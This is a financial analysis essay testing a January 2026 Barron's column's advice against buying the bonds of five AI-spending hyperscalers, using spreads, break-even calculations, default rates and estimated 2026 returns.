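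Fiber-optic cable lasts much longer, and later internet companies made good use of the networks. The original lenders still recovered little because too many companies had built the same thing, and the price an asset can sell for during a glut matters more to lenders than how long it lasts.

Chips' short life may even help to end a glut. Unused cable can keep prices down for years, while a surplus of chips shrinks as they age if companies stop buying more. Shale wells also run down quickly, yet US oil production stayed high after the price fell. *Oil and debt* suggests that indebted producers kept pumping to pay their interest. Data-center companies with large debts might likewise keep renting out chips at almost any price that covers the electricity, which would lower revenue for everyone.

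The AI buildout could also produce a larger glut than telecoms did. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost about 2.8% of US economic output a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 0.8% for telecoms and fiber from 1996 to 2003. The projection assumes that companies add 200 gigawatts of capacity, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that shortages of power and chips could prevent that.

Resale values matter most to lenders who depend on one project or a weaker tenant. The earlier booms are therefore a better guide to the risks of lending to smaller AI borrowers, and to some extent Oracle, than to the risks of lending to the other four hyperscalers.

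### Losses without a default

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that lenders lose money from overbuilding well before anybody defaults, and energy bonds support this. High-yield energy bonds lost nearly 24% in 2015, compared with 4.5% for the broader high-yield market, according to AllianceBernstein's *The High Yield Sell-Off More Like 2002 Than 2008* (2016). Fitch counted $14.9 billion of energy defaults that year. Indexology Blog's *The Highs and Lows of the High Yield Energy and Materials Sectors* (2015) shows that the sector's high-yield bonds had peaked at $207 billion, so the defaults were only about 7% of that peak. Most of the year's loss came from falling prices on bonds that were still paying.

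Those prices fell partly because investors correctly expected the defaults of 2016. The same loss is much less likely when investors have little reason to expect a default. The experience of investment-grade oil companies suggests that a serious AI glut could lower the stronger hyperscalers' ratings by a notch or two. If that widened spreads by 30 basis points, a bond with a duration of 8 would lose about 2.4% of its price, and a 30-year bond with a duration of 17 would lose about 5%.

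A company that falls to junk is in a worse position. Altman and Bana found that such companies defaulted at an average rate of 4.19% a year from 1985 to 2002, not far below the 5.15% for companies that had been junk from the start. Fitch Ratings reported in *Energy Bond Missed Payments Accelerate; DDEs Losing Appeal* (2016) that nearly $33 billion of energy bonds fell to junk in February 2016 alone, when investors were already struggling with the sector's defaults. Oracle's borrowings are almost four times that amount.

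## Whether the extra yield paid for the risk

Premise 5, the last, is that the hyperscalers' bonds didn't pay investors enough for these risks. The fair test uses only the yields and forecasts from January 2026.

### A year of extra yield against a wider spread

Vanjani gives a yield of 4.17% for the ten-year Treasury note. Subtracting it from each company's ten-year yield gives the spread.

| Company | Ten-year yield | Spread (basis points) | Extra yield a year on $1,000 | Break-even widening (basis points) |
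| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 4.22% | 5 | $0.50 | 0.6 |
| Alphabet | 4.69% | 52 | $5.20 | 6.5 |
| Amazon | 4.69% | 52 | $5.20 | 6.5 |
| Meta | 4.92% | 75 | $7.50 | 9.4 |
| Oracle | 5.78% | 161 | $16.10 | 20.1 |

The last column shows how far the spread can widen in a year before the lender would have done better with Treasuries:

break-even widening ≈ spread ÷ duration

The table uses a duration of 8, which is about right for a ten-year bond. Someone who lends Amazon $1,000 earns $5.20 more a year than someone who puts the same amount in a Treasury note. If Amazon's spread widens by 6.5 basis points, the bond's price falls by about $5.20, which cancels a year's extra income.

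These margins were small compared with recent price moves. Vanjani reports that hyperscaler spreads had widened by as much as 60 basis points since mid-September 2025, three times Oracle's break-even. Bank of America figures reported by Fortune (2025) show that between September 1 and November 14, Oracle's spread widened by 48 basis points, Meta's by 15 and Alphabet's by 10. In those eleven weeks, each company's bondholders lost more than a year of extra yield, even if that yield is calculated at January's higher spreads.

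Spreads that have widened don't have to keep widening, and new buyers were getting more extra yield than those who bought in September. But in late November, J.P. Morgan's strategists predicted that spreads on high-grade US corporate bonds would widen by about 15 basis points in 2026, according to The Star's *AI bond deluge forces some to seek MBS shelter* (2025). If the hyperscalers' spreads had widened by only that average amount, Amazon's bond would have lagged Treasuries by about 0.7% over the year and Meta's by about 0.5%, while Oracle's would have beaten them by 0.4%.

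The same forecast was bad news for corporate bonds in general, so much of the case against the extra yield on the hyperscalers' bonds applied to any company's bonds. GMO's *Structured Credit* (2025) calculated a break-even of 11 basis points for the whole US investment-grade index in July 2025, when its spread was 76 basis points. By the end of the year the spread was 78, in the lowest 2% of its 20-year range, as Nicholas Elfner of the bond manager Breckinridge notes in *Q1 2026 Corporate Bond Market Outlook* (2026).

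Many buyers preferred a more flattering calculation, which divides the whole yield, rather than just the spread, by duration. Bloomberg's *‘Will I Lose Money?’* (2025) describes how investors used it to justify buying at narrow spreads. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Why carry is king even as spreads tighten* gives a result of about 72 basis points for investment-grade bonds in January. For Amazon's bond, the result is 4.69% ÷ 8, or 59 basis points.

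That figure is the correct threshold for an outright loss, assuming Treasury yields don't change. But a ten-year Treasury note would also have paid the income behind 52 of the 59 basis points. Only the remaining 6.5 compensate the investor for lending to Amazon, so only they matter for premise 5.

### Expected losses from default

The spread looks much more generous beside the record of defaults. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) gives the share of companies with each rating that defaulted within ten years, averaged over 1981 to 2024. If lenders recover 40% after a default, the average loss is:

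expected loss per year ≈ ten-year default rate × (1 − recovery rate) ÷ 10

| Company | S&P rating, January 2026 | Ten-year default rate for that rating | Expected loss a year (basis points) | Ten-year chance of default that would cancel the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | AAA | 0.67% | 4 | 0.8% |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 0.37% | 2 | 8.7% |
| Amazon | AA | 0.83% | 5 | 8.7% |
| Meta | AA- | 0.59% | 4 | 12.5% |
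| Oracle | BBB | 2.50% | 15 | 26.8% |

AA+ has a better default record than AAA because so few highly rated companies have ever defaulted. The small differences among the top four ratings therefore mean little.

The spread was at least ten times the expected loss for every company except Microsoft. Lenders to Amazon would earn less on average than they would from Treasuries only if Amazon were nearly as likely to default as a company rated BB, two steps below investment grade. For Oracle's lenders to earn less than Treasuries, Oracle would have to default about as often as companies rated B-, far below investment grade. The historical default rate for BBB companies may understate Oracle's risk, given its borrowing plans, but even the rate for BB companies implies an expected loss of only 56 basis points a year.

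This doesn't make the bonds cheap, because spreads on safe companies nearly always exceed the expected loss by a wide margin. The average bond in the AA index paid 48 basis points, by Elfner's figures, against an expected loss of about 4. Amazon and Alphabet therefore paid roughly the usual rate for their ratings, plus 4 basis points for the large supply of new bonds that everyone expected. Microsoft paid 29 basis points less than the average AAA bond. The comparison is rough because the indexes mix maturities, but Microsoft's lenders clearly earned almost nothing extra for holding its bonds instead of a Treasury note.

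### Why a patient lender and a fund disagree

Amazon's spread was about ten times what a lender needed to cover defaults, but less than half of what a fund needed if J.P. Morgan's forecast was right. The amounts needed differ because the lender and the fund have different lengths of time to collect the extra yield.

The break-even grows every year because the extra yield accumulates while the bond's duration shrinks. After three years, Amazon's lender has collected 156 basis points more than a Treasury owner, and the bond's duration has fallen to about 6, so the spread can be 26 basis points wider than at the start before the lender falls behind. After eight years, the spread can be more than 200 basis points wider.

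Insurers and pension funds can often wait that long, because many of them buy a 30-year bond to cover a payment due in 30 years. A mutual fund manager may have to explain a bad year long before the bond matures. Neil Sun of RBC told Quartz that American pension funds and insurers buy roughly 30% of US investment-grade bonds, and that overseas investors buy a similar share.

Even an investor who holds a bond to maturity loses something when spreads widen. Suppose Amazon's spread widens by 30 basis points the day after an insurer buys the bond. The insurer still gets every payment, but a buyer who had waited one day would earn $3 more each year on every $1,000. Those ten extra payments are worth about $24 today, the same as the fall in the bond's price. The insurer doesn't have to report the loss in the same way, but it will earn less than if it had waited.

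Downgrades cost a fund more than defaults do. By S&P's count, 7.5% of companies rated in the AA category fell to A within a year, and another 0.44% fell to BBB. At the index spreads of December 2025, a bond with a duration of 8 would lose about 1.3% of its price on a downgrade to A and 3.9% on a downgrade to BBB. On average, downgrades would cost the owner of an AA bond about 11 basis points a year, and default roughly one in the first year, which together are well below the spread of 52.

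The extra yield doesn't cover the loss in a year when spreads widen across the market. Reuters Breakingviews' *Bond investors hitch one-way ride on AI big dipper* (2025) reports a UBS scenario in which AI revenue disappoints and the average investment-grade spread more than doubles to 200 basis points. From a starting spread of 78 basis points, and with a duration of 6.7, the index would lose about 8% of its value, or more than ten years of extra yield. An investor who otherwise expected spreads to hold steady would have preferred corporate bonds to Treasuries only if they put the chance of this happening within a year below about one in ten. Reasonable people could disagree about the odds in January 2026, but one in ten wasn't an absurd probability for an AI slump.

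### The case for buying

Janet Rilling of Allspring had recently bought Meta's ten-year and 30-year bonds for a mutual fund and an exchange-traded fund that follow the firm's Core Plus strategy. In September she had bought Oracle's five-year and ten-year bonds. Vanjani describes managers like her as trying to beat low-risk benchmarks that consist largely of government bonds. Meta's extra 75 basis points of yield help them do that, and a fund can keep the position small. A fund with 1% of its money in Meta's ten-year bonds would lose about 0.05% of its value if their spread widened by 60 basis points.

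For a manager measured against a corporate bond index, Treasuries aren't the natural alternative, because the clients have asked for corporate bonds. Ed Al-Hussainy of Columbia Threadneedle, who was himself looking elsewhere, told Vanjani that the extra spread was "so fantastic" for managers with such mandates. Meta paid 27 basis points more than the average AA bond and 11 more than the average A bond. M&G's *Tech issues* (2026) made this argument in March, pointing out that investors could earn more from these strong companies than from weaker ones. M&G expected some of the giants to have leverage ratios of 0.4 to 0.7 even after borrowing billions of dollars, while the average investment-grade company's was just under 3.

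The argument is good on default risk. But a manager who swaps an average AA bond for Meta's gains 27 basis points a year, and loses that year's gain if Meta's spread widens by 3.4 basis points more than the other bond's. So the swap is still a bet that new supply won't push Meta's bonds down much further relative to the rest of the market.

In the week of Vanjani's column, William Hoffman of the financial news service 9fin reported in *US IG Wrap* that the bonds Oracle had sold in September had already fallen by around 10 points, or $100 on every $1,000. That figure probably describes the longest of the bonds. A 30-year bond with a duration of 14 loses that much when its yield rises by about 0.7 percentage points, while a ten-year bond's yield would have to rise by about 1.25 percentage points. Shorter bonds like Rilling's would have lost less.

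An Ohio carpenters' pension plan was leading a lawsuit over Oracle's $18 billion bond sale. The investors said Oracle and its banks had misled them, because another $38 billion of borrowing followed seven weeks later. A banker told Hoffman the complaint was hard to believe when everyone had spent the year talking about enormous supply. If the banker is right, the buyers knew about the risk and charged too little for it, which is close to what Vanjani argues.

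### Mortgage bonds and bank bonds

The professionals who disliked the hyperscalers' bonds mostly preferred two alternatives, which should have to pass the same tests.

The first is agency mortgage bonds, which pass on the monthly payments of American homeowners. Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees the payments, so investors lose nothing if homeowners default. Loomis Sayles' *Three Questions on GSEs' $200 Billion Agency MBS Purchase Program* (2026) puts their spread at roughly 37 basis points on January 9. Adding the ten-year Treasury yield gives about 4.5%, not much less than Amazon's 4.69%.

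Their particular risk is prepayment. When interest rates fall, homeowners refinance, and investors get their money back just when new bonds pay less. When rates rise, homeowners keep their old loans and investors wait longer for their money. The bonds therefore gain less than other bonds when yields fall and can lose more when yields rise. The spread left after subtracting the cost of this risk was only 29 basis points at the end of November, according to Pioneer Investments (2025). With a duration of 6, the break-even is about 5 basis points, lower than Amazon's.

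The timing was also awkward, because agency mortgage bonds had just returned 8.58% in 2025, their best year since 2002 (Janus Henderson, *MBS just had its best year since 2002*, 2026). On January 8, President Trump announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy $200 billion of them, and the adjusted spread narrowed by a further seven basis points the next day. Loomis Sayles thought the price already reflected most of the program and noted that fund managers already owned a lot of these bonds. Pimco's *A New Tailwind for Agency MBS* still called them historically cheap, though Pimco itself owned a lot of them. The stronger argument for them is that they have no default risk and were gaining a large new buyer, while the hyperscalers were adding a large supply of new bonds.

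Bank bonds paid investors better. By Elfner's figures, they yielded 4.52% at the end of 2025, with a spread of 71 basis points. That implies a Treasury yield of only 3.81%, so the bonds must be shorter than ten years on average. If their duration were 5, their break-even would be about 14 basis points, twice Amazon's and well above Meta's.

Bank bonds were also expected to benefit from lower supply. Ryan Jungk of Newfleet expected banks to borrow less, and Elfner cites a forecast that their net bond sales might fall by 40% in 2026 because regulators had eased a capital rule. The easing is less welcome to bondholders than the fall in supply, since it lets banks operate with a thinner capital cushion. But Bloomberg's *Goldman Raising $16 Billion in Record Wall Street Bank Bond Sale* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs raised $16 billion on January 15, the day before Vanjani's column came out,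 in the largest investment-grade bond sale ever by a Wall Street bank. Banks usually borrow early in the year, so this didn't disprove the forecast, and Hoffman found that investors bought the week's $40 billion of bank bonds with little or no concession.

A bank's particular risk is a run, which can destroy it in days. S&P Global rated Silicon Valley Bank BBB+ a year before it failed in March 2023. Lenders to a technology company usually have more warning of trouble. Even so, bank bonds were the better of the two alternatives for investors who thought the hyperscalers' bonds paid too little.

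### What avoiding the bonds means for different investors

Someone who buys individual bonds can avoid the hyperscalers at little cost. An investor who chooses the Treasury note over Amazon's bond gives up $5.20 a year on $1,000, and often less, because American states don't tax interest on Treasuries. For an investor who pays 5% state income tax, Amazon's advantage shrinks to about $2.90, and Microsoft's bond pays less than the Treasury note after tax. People who buy individual bonds may also own too few to absorb a default, which is a good reason to be stricter than a fund.

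For an active fund, owning none of the bonds is a fairly small bet against its benchmark. Breckinridge's *The Price of AI* (2026) found that the combined weight of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle in Bloomberg's US corporate index rose from 2.2% to 4.1% in the year to April 1, 2026. A fund that replaces a 4% weight with Treasuries gives up about 0.03% of its value a year. If all four companies' spreads widen by 60 basis points, it gains about 0.19% against the index. The banks that recommended an underweight were suggesting a smaller version of this bet.

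The owner of an index fund can't avoid these bonds without selling the fund. The owner's exposure depends on which index the fund follows. Reuters Breakingviews noted in November that Oracle's debt was among the five largest holdings of LQD, a $33 billion exchange-traded fund of investment-grade corporate bonds. A broad bond fund owns much less, because it also holds Treasuries and mortgage bonds. Corporate debt made up just over 21% of Morningstar's core US bond index in January, according to Morningstar's *The Bond Market Risk Investors Are Overlooking Right Now* (2026). The four companies account for 4.1% of that debt, so an investor with $10,000 in such a fund has lent them about $86. If their spreads widened by 60 basis points, the investor would lose around $4.

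Selling a broad bond fund to avoid a loss of that size would make little sense. An investor who worries about AI and also owns a US stock fund almost certainly has far more to lose in the stock fund. Baynes does call the compensation for the growing concentration in corporate bonds "thin", and advises investors to know what they own and watch for signs of strain, such as larger new-issue concessions on AI debt.

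### Buying some, buying short or waiting

Vanjani's advice also leaves out several positions between owning all five companies' bonds and owning none.

One option is to lend to the four stronger companies and skip Oracle. This removes most of the default risk, because the other companies' finances are stronger. In late 2025, Alphabet was spending 56% of its cash flow on investment and Meta 85%, while Oracle was spending 132%, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Axios. But skipping Oracle does little to protect against the supply of new bonds, and it gives up the only one of the five bonds that paid enough extra yield to cover the loss implied by J.P. Morgan's forecast. The option suits a lender who will hold to maturity, and that lender should probably skip Microsoft too, because its 5 basis points of extra yield barely cover the expected loss from default.

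Shorter maturities are a better answer to the supply problem. Janus Henderson's *How to play the AI mega theme in fixed income* gives a spread of 35 basis points for Alphabet bonds with about the same duration as a bond due in 2030. If that duration is 4, the break-even is nearly 9 basis points, compared with 6.5 for the ten-year bond, and a widening of 60 basis points costs 2.4% instead of 4.8%. Longer maturities made the trade worse. Meta's 30-year bonds paid a spread of 98 basis points when it sold them in October, but with a duration of about 14, their break-even was only about 7, compared with 9.4 for its ten-year bonds in January. A short lender also gets the money back before the companies' debts have decades to grow, but earns a lower yield and doesn't know what the next bond will pay.

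Stephen Mullin and Robert Vanden Assem, who manage investment-grade bonds, preferred to wait. In *2026 Investment Grade Credit Outlook*, they recommended keeping some money in Treasuries and buying corporate bonds when prices weakened. An investor who waits a year to buy Amazon's bond gives up 52 basis points of income, and comes out ahead only if the spread widens by more than the break-even.

An investor who waits also has to decide what yield would be high enough. For a fund with a one-year horizon that expected spreads to widen by 15 basis points, a bond with a duration of 8 had to pay at least 120 basis points over Treasuries, plus a few more for default, so Amazon's bond would have had to yield about 5.4%. But an insurer planning to hold it for ten years could reasonably have bought at 4.69%.

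## How the stocks and bonds performed in 2025 and 2026

Someone who bought any of the five hyperscalers' ten-year bonds on January 16, 2026, when Vanjani's column came out, had probably lost money by December 4. Equal investments in the five companies' shares had probably lost more. Rising Treasury yields caused most of the loss on four of the bonds, and the fall in Oracle's stock caused most of the loss on the shares.

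### The shares

Vanjani reports that an equal-weight basket of the companies' shares, which holds the same dollar amount of each, rose 23% in 2025, while the S&P 500 rose 16%. The table gives each company's share-price change, without dividends.

| Company | 2025 | End of 2025 to October 29, 2026 | Both periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | +65.4% | −9.3% | +50% |
| Oracle | +17.0% | −28.4% | −16% |
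| Microsoft | +14.7% | +9.6% | +26% |
| Meta | +12.7% | −5.4% | +7% |
| Amazon | +5.2% | +5.6% | +11% |
| Average of the five | +23.0% | −5.6% | +15% |
| S&P 500 | +16.4% | +12.8% | +31% |

The 23% is correct, but it depends on Alphabet's excellent year. The other four companies rose by an average of 12.4%, four percentage points less than the index. Only Alphabet and Oracle beat the index, Oracle by less than a percentage point. The column's comparison is therefore weak evidence that shares in companies building AI data centers were a good investment in general.

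The 2026 figures are less certain because they come from a single tally, but they are consistent with other prices. Meta sold shares at $625 in late October, 5.3% below its price at the end of 2025. Moadel (2026) reports in *Oracle Is Down 34% in 2026* that Oracle's stock was down 34% for the year by November 12, which is consistent with a loss of 28.4% two weeks earlier.

One company again dominated the average in 2026, this time by pulling it down. Without Oracle, the basket was almost flat by October 29, though it still trailed the index by nearly 13 points. The results are similar when measured from January 16 instead of the end of 2025. The five companies lost an average of about 5%, while the index gained about 11%.

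Shareholders also disliked the spending that worried lenders. Azhar (2026), in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*, reported for Reuters that they sold Meta shares after the company's first cash burn in more than a decade, and Alphabet shares a week later for the same reason. Microsoft expected to keep generating free cash flow through June 2027, and its shares had risen the most of the five companies.

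Stocks did much worse in November. The S&P 500 was near 6,950 on November 20, roughly its level when the column appeared, before recovering to 7,297 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The December 4 level was about 5% above that of January 16.

Oracle's shares didn't recover. Ehsan's *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* (2026) reported that by November 21 they had fallen almost 70% from their 2025 peak. The company had declared itself fully funded the evening before. News then broke that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months. Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-center deal with OpenAI, fell 9.5% on December 4, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. Earlier that day the shares had been down 8.2% at $98.69, according to 第一财经's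 *甲骨文跌超8%* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, so they must have closed at about $97, half their price in January.

By December 4, Oracle's fall would have left the basket down about 9% since the column even if the other four shares had held their October prices. If those four had moved with the index, the basket would have been down about 14%.

### The bonds in 2025

Vanjani gives no matching return for the bonds in 2025, but it can be estimated from Treasury yields. The ten-year yield fell from about 4.57% to 4.17% that year, so a ten-year Treasury note bought at the start gained about $30 in price on every $1,000. It also paid $45.70 in interest, for a total return of roughly 7.5%.

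A hyperscaler's bond paid a little more interest but lost some value when spreads widened in the autumn. Meta's spread widened by 15 basis points between September and mid-November, which would have lowered the price of a ten-year bond by about 1.1%. If spreads had barely moved before then, the bond returned about 7% for the year. Oracle's bond did worse. If its spread widened by the full 60 basis points that Vanjani mentions, the bond lost more than 4% of its price and returned 4% or 5%, despite the higher interest.

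So the bonds made money in 2025 because Treasury yields fell, even as investors abruptly became less willing to lend to these companies. In mid-November, Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) noted that just two weeks earlier, investors had offered to buy four times as much new debt as Meta was selling. In December, after Oracle disclosed higher spending than investors expected, they traded about $1.4 billion of bonds from Oracle, Meta and Amazon in a single morning. Wirz (2025), in *Bond Markets Flash Warning About AI Bubble Risk*, put that at roughly 7% of corporate bond trading.

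The shares returned 23% and the bonds returned 4% to 7%. Shares are riskier and 2025 was a good year, so the gap isn't evidence that the bonds were a mistake.

### Rising Treasury yields in 2026

Treasury yields rose in 2026, which hurt bondholders. The ten-year yield was 4.17% in Vanjani's column, and *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (Ehsan, 2026) put it at 4.49% by June. On October 29 Microsoft sold ten-year notes that yielded 5.55%, 65 basis points more than Treasuries, so the Treasury yield was then about 4.90%. It reached 5.08% in early December and ended December 4 at 5.02%. Xinhua reported that traders saw a roughly 95% chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase the following week.

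The rise of 0.73 percentage points up to October 29 is enough to cause a substantial loss. At a duration of 8:

8 × 0.73% ≈ 5.8% of the bond's price

By December 4, the yield had risen 0.85 percentage points. A ten-year Treasury note bought in January had about nine years left by then, so its price had become slightly less sensitive to yields. Its price, recalculated from the remaining payments, had fallen about 6.2%. The note had also paid 3.7% in interest, so its owner had lost 2.5% in total without taking any risk on AI companies.

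The bonds the column preferred also did poorly. Bank bonds yielded about 4.5% at the start of the year, and comparable Treasury yields then rose by roughly 1.1 percentage points. If the banks' spreads didn't change and the bonds' duration was about 5, their owners lost around 1%, counting interest. Agency mortgage bonds probably lost about 2%, partly because homeowners refinanced less.

These losses were smaller than the Treasury note's because the bonds had shorter durations. A shorter hyperscaler bond would have given the same protection. The case against these five borrowers in particular depends on their spreads.

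### Why Microsoft's spread didn't rise by 60 basis points

Microsoft's ten-year spread was 5 basis points in January and 65 on the notes it sold in October. The two figures are for different kinds of bond, so the difference doesn't by itself show that lenders had become far more nervous about the company.

Microsoft's January spread was for an old bond. The company hadn't sold new bonds since 2017, so investors who wanted its debt had few to choose from and paid a high price. In October, Microsoft had to find buyers for $25 billion of new debt at once.

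Atkins' report on the sale makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Microsoft's old bonds due in 2057 traded at a spread of 74 basis points that week, while Atkins gives 95 for the new ones due in 2056. Both have the same borrower and they mature only about a year apart, so fear of default can explain very little of the 21-point gap.

Some of the gap comes from the interest the bonds pay. The old bonds have a 4.5% coupon and yielded 6.07%, so $1,000 of face value cost about $780. In a bankruptcy, their owners could generally claim the full $1,000, the same as someone who had paid full price for a new bond. They have less money at risk for the same claim, so they can accept a narrower spread.

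Subtracting the 21 basis points from October's spread of 65 leaves about 44, compared with 5 in January. On this estimate, the spread on an old ten-year Microsoft bond widened by about 40 basis points rather than 60. The gap between old and new bonds may be smaller at ten years than at 30, and if so, the spread widened by more than this estimate.

Microsoft's January spread may also be too low, because it was measured against a ten-year Treasury. If the bond had only nine years left, the matching Treasury would have yielded a little less. A difference of a few basis points could easily double Microsoft's spread, though it would hardly affect Oracle's, which was 161 basis points.

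Microsoft paid 65 basis points more than Treasuries on the notes it sold in October 2026, less than the 85 it paid on ten-year notes in January 2017. The new notes still had a much higher yield, 5.55% compared with about 3.3%, entirely because Treasury yields had risen.

Atkins found that spreads on several of the new notes widened by 2 to 3 basis points the next day, after disappointing news from Amazon and Intel. That widening cost a buyer of the ten-year notes about $2 on every $1,000.

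### Spreads at the other four companies

Oracle's bonds fell the furthest. In August, a bond due in February 2031 yielded 6.23%, about 180 basis points more than Treasuries, according to Advisor Perspectives. On December 4, Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% and its 2050 bonds 8.729%, both records, according to *甲骨文大跌超8%，创近3年新低* (2026), a Chinese market report from 中金在线. A bond due in 2036 would probably have yielded about 8.5%, which implies a ten-year spread of around 350 basis points, up from 161 in January.

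The other three companies' dollar spreads are harder to estimate. They were still fairly flat when Lebowitz wrote in August, but Alphabet's large concession that month and the weakness of Microsoft's old bonds in October suggest they had widened by December.

Alphabet sold euro bonds on November 2 and Meta on November 4, and investors placed a record €53 billion of orders for Meta's €9 billion of bonds. Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, compared bonds of similar maturity and found that Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's. In January, Meta's ten-year dollar spread was 1.44 times Alphabet's. This suggests that investors had barely changed their view of Meta relative to Alphabet, although S&P had lowered the outlook on Meta's rating to negative on October 30.

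The same sales suggest that both companies' spreads had risen. Meta's 2038 euro bonds yielded 0.53 percentage points more than Alphabet's 2039 bonds, compared with a gap of 0.23 points between their ten-year dollar bonds in January. If Meta's spread was still about 1.4 times Alphabet's, the wider gap means both spreads had grown. Longer maturities explain some of this, and the euro market uses a different benchmark, so these figures can't give an exact dollar spread.

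### What each bond returned

The next table shows the estimated return on a ten-year bond from January 16 to December 4. The calculation assumes that spreads at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta widened by 40 basis points, the same as the estimate for Microsoft, and that Microsoft's spread didn't change after October. Each bond starts at face value with the yield that Vanjani gives.

| Bond | Interest earned | Price change from Treasury yields | Price change from spreads | Total return | Return minus the Treasury's |
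| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Treasury | 3.7% | −6.2% | 0 | −2.5% | 0 |
| Microsoft | 3.7% | −6.1% | −2.7% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% | −6.0% | −2.7% | −4.6% | −2.1% |
| Amazon | 4.1% | −6.0% | −2.7% | −4.6% | −2.1% |
| Meta | 4.3% | −6.0% | −2.7% | −4.3% | −1.8% |
| Oracle | 5.1% | −5.7% | −11.3% | −11.9% | −9.4% |

Each 10 basis points of spread widening beyond 40 lowers the return on the Alphabet, Amazon and Meta bonds by about 0.7 points, and each 10 short of 40 raises it by the same amount. With no widening, these bonds would have beaten the Treasury note by 0.6 to 0.9 points. With 60 basis points of widening, they would have trailed it by more than 3 points.

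Higher Treasury yields accounted for more than two-thirds of the estimated price loss on each company's bonds except Oracle's. For Oracle, wider spreads accounted for about twice as much of the loss as higher Treasury yields did.

### Avoiding the bonds

On these estimates, Vanjani was right to advise against the bonds, but following the advice would have saved most investors little. Someone who replaced a $1,000 Amazon bond with a Treasury note of the same maturity would have lost about $25 instead of $46. That $21 saving disappears if Amazon's spread in fact widened by only a few basis points.

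Replacing Oracle's bond would have saved about $94. Most of the evidence in Vanjani's favor comes from Oracle, which the column singles out as the outlier. An investor who bought equal amounts of all five bonds would have lost about 6%. Without Oracle, the loss would have been less than 5%, and about half of that would have come from holding any ten-year bonds while Treasury yields rose.

Spreads in the broader market had hardly changed. Brill's figure for late November was about the same as the average at the end of 2025. An average corporate bond of the same duration therefore probably did slightly better than a Treasury note, because it paid more interest. Comparing the hyperscalers' bonds with other corporate bonds makes a stronger case against them than comparing them with Treasuries, because a fund that had to own corporate bonds could have avoided the extra loss by lending to other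 companies.

### Buying the shares instead

The advice to "stick to the stock market" is harder to judge because Vanjani doesn't say which shares to buy. If it means the whole market, it worked, because the S&P 500 gained about 5% between January 16 and December 4 while all five bonds probably lost money. But most of the index has little to do with building AI data centers, so its gain doesn't show that shares were the better way to bet on AI.

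If Barron's meant the five companies whose 2025 gains begin the column, its advice to avoid their bonds did badly. The shares lost an average of at least 9% if the four companies other than Oracle did no better than hold their October prices, while the bonds lost about 6%. Oracle's bondholders were right to worry about its spending, but one who moved to its shares because of its debt would have lost about half the money instead of 12%.

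The results were better at Microsoft, whose shares rose by roughly 15% from January 16 to October 29 while its old ten-year bonds probably lost money. An investor who followed the same advice at both companies would have done well with one and badly with the other, so the average is a poor guide to how most people who bought a single stock did.

A cautious investor might follow the advice more sensibly by putting $900 in Treasury notes and spreading $100 across the five stocks, rather than replacing $1,000 of bonds with $1,000 of shares. That mix would have lost between 3% and 4% by December 4, less than the five bonds did, and would have worked better than the shares alone. It also protects most of the money if AI companies do badly and leaves some chance of a large gain if they do well.

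### Why eleven months can't settle the question

The result depends heavily on the comparison's end date. On October 29 the S&P 500 was up about 11% since the column, but three weeks later it had lost almost all of that gain. Oracle's shares fell 9.5% on the last day alone, so the same comparison made a few days earlier would have shown a noticeably smaller loss.

Share returns vary so much that even a good strategy often fails for a year. Suppose shares like these beat bonds by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points in the yearly difference. They would still do worse than bonds in about 42% of years. The number of years needed before the average advantage is twice its likely error is:

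(2 × 25 ÷ 5)² = 100 years

The exact numbers are debatable, and 25 points may be too low for a basket of only five companies, but eleven months is too short under any reasonable choice of numbers. The 2025 gain that Vanjani cites has the same weakness as the 2026 loss. Each reflects one company more than the merits of shares in general.

The bond results are less volatile, but they don't measure the risk of default, which is what most distinguishes these bonds from Treasuries. None of the five companies defaulted in 2026, but we would expect that even if the chance of default over ten years were several times higher than investors thought. The results so far mainly reflect price changes, and an investor who holds Amazon's bond until 2036 will still earn more than the owner of the Treasury note if Amazon makes every payment.
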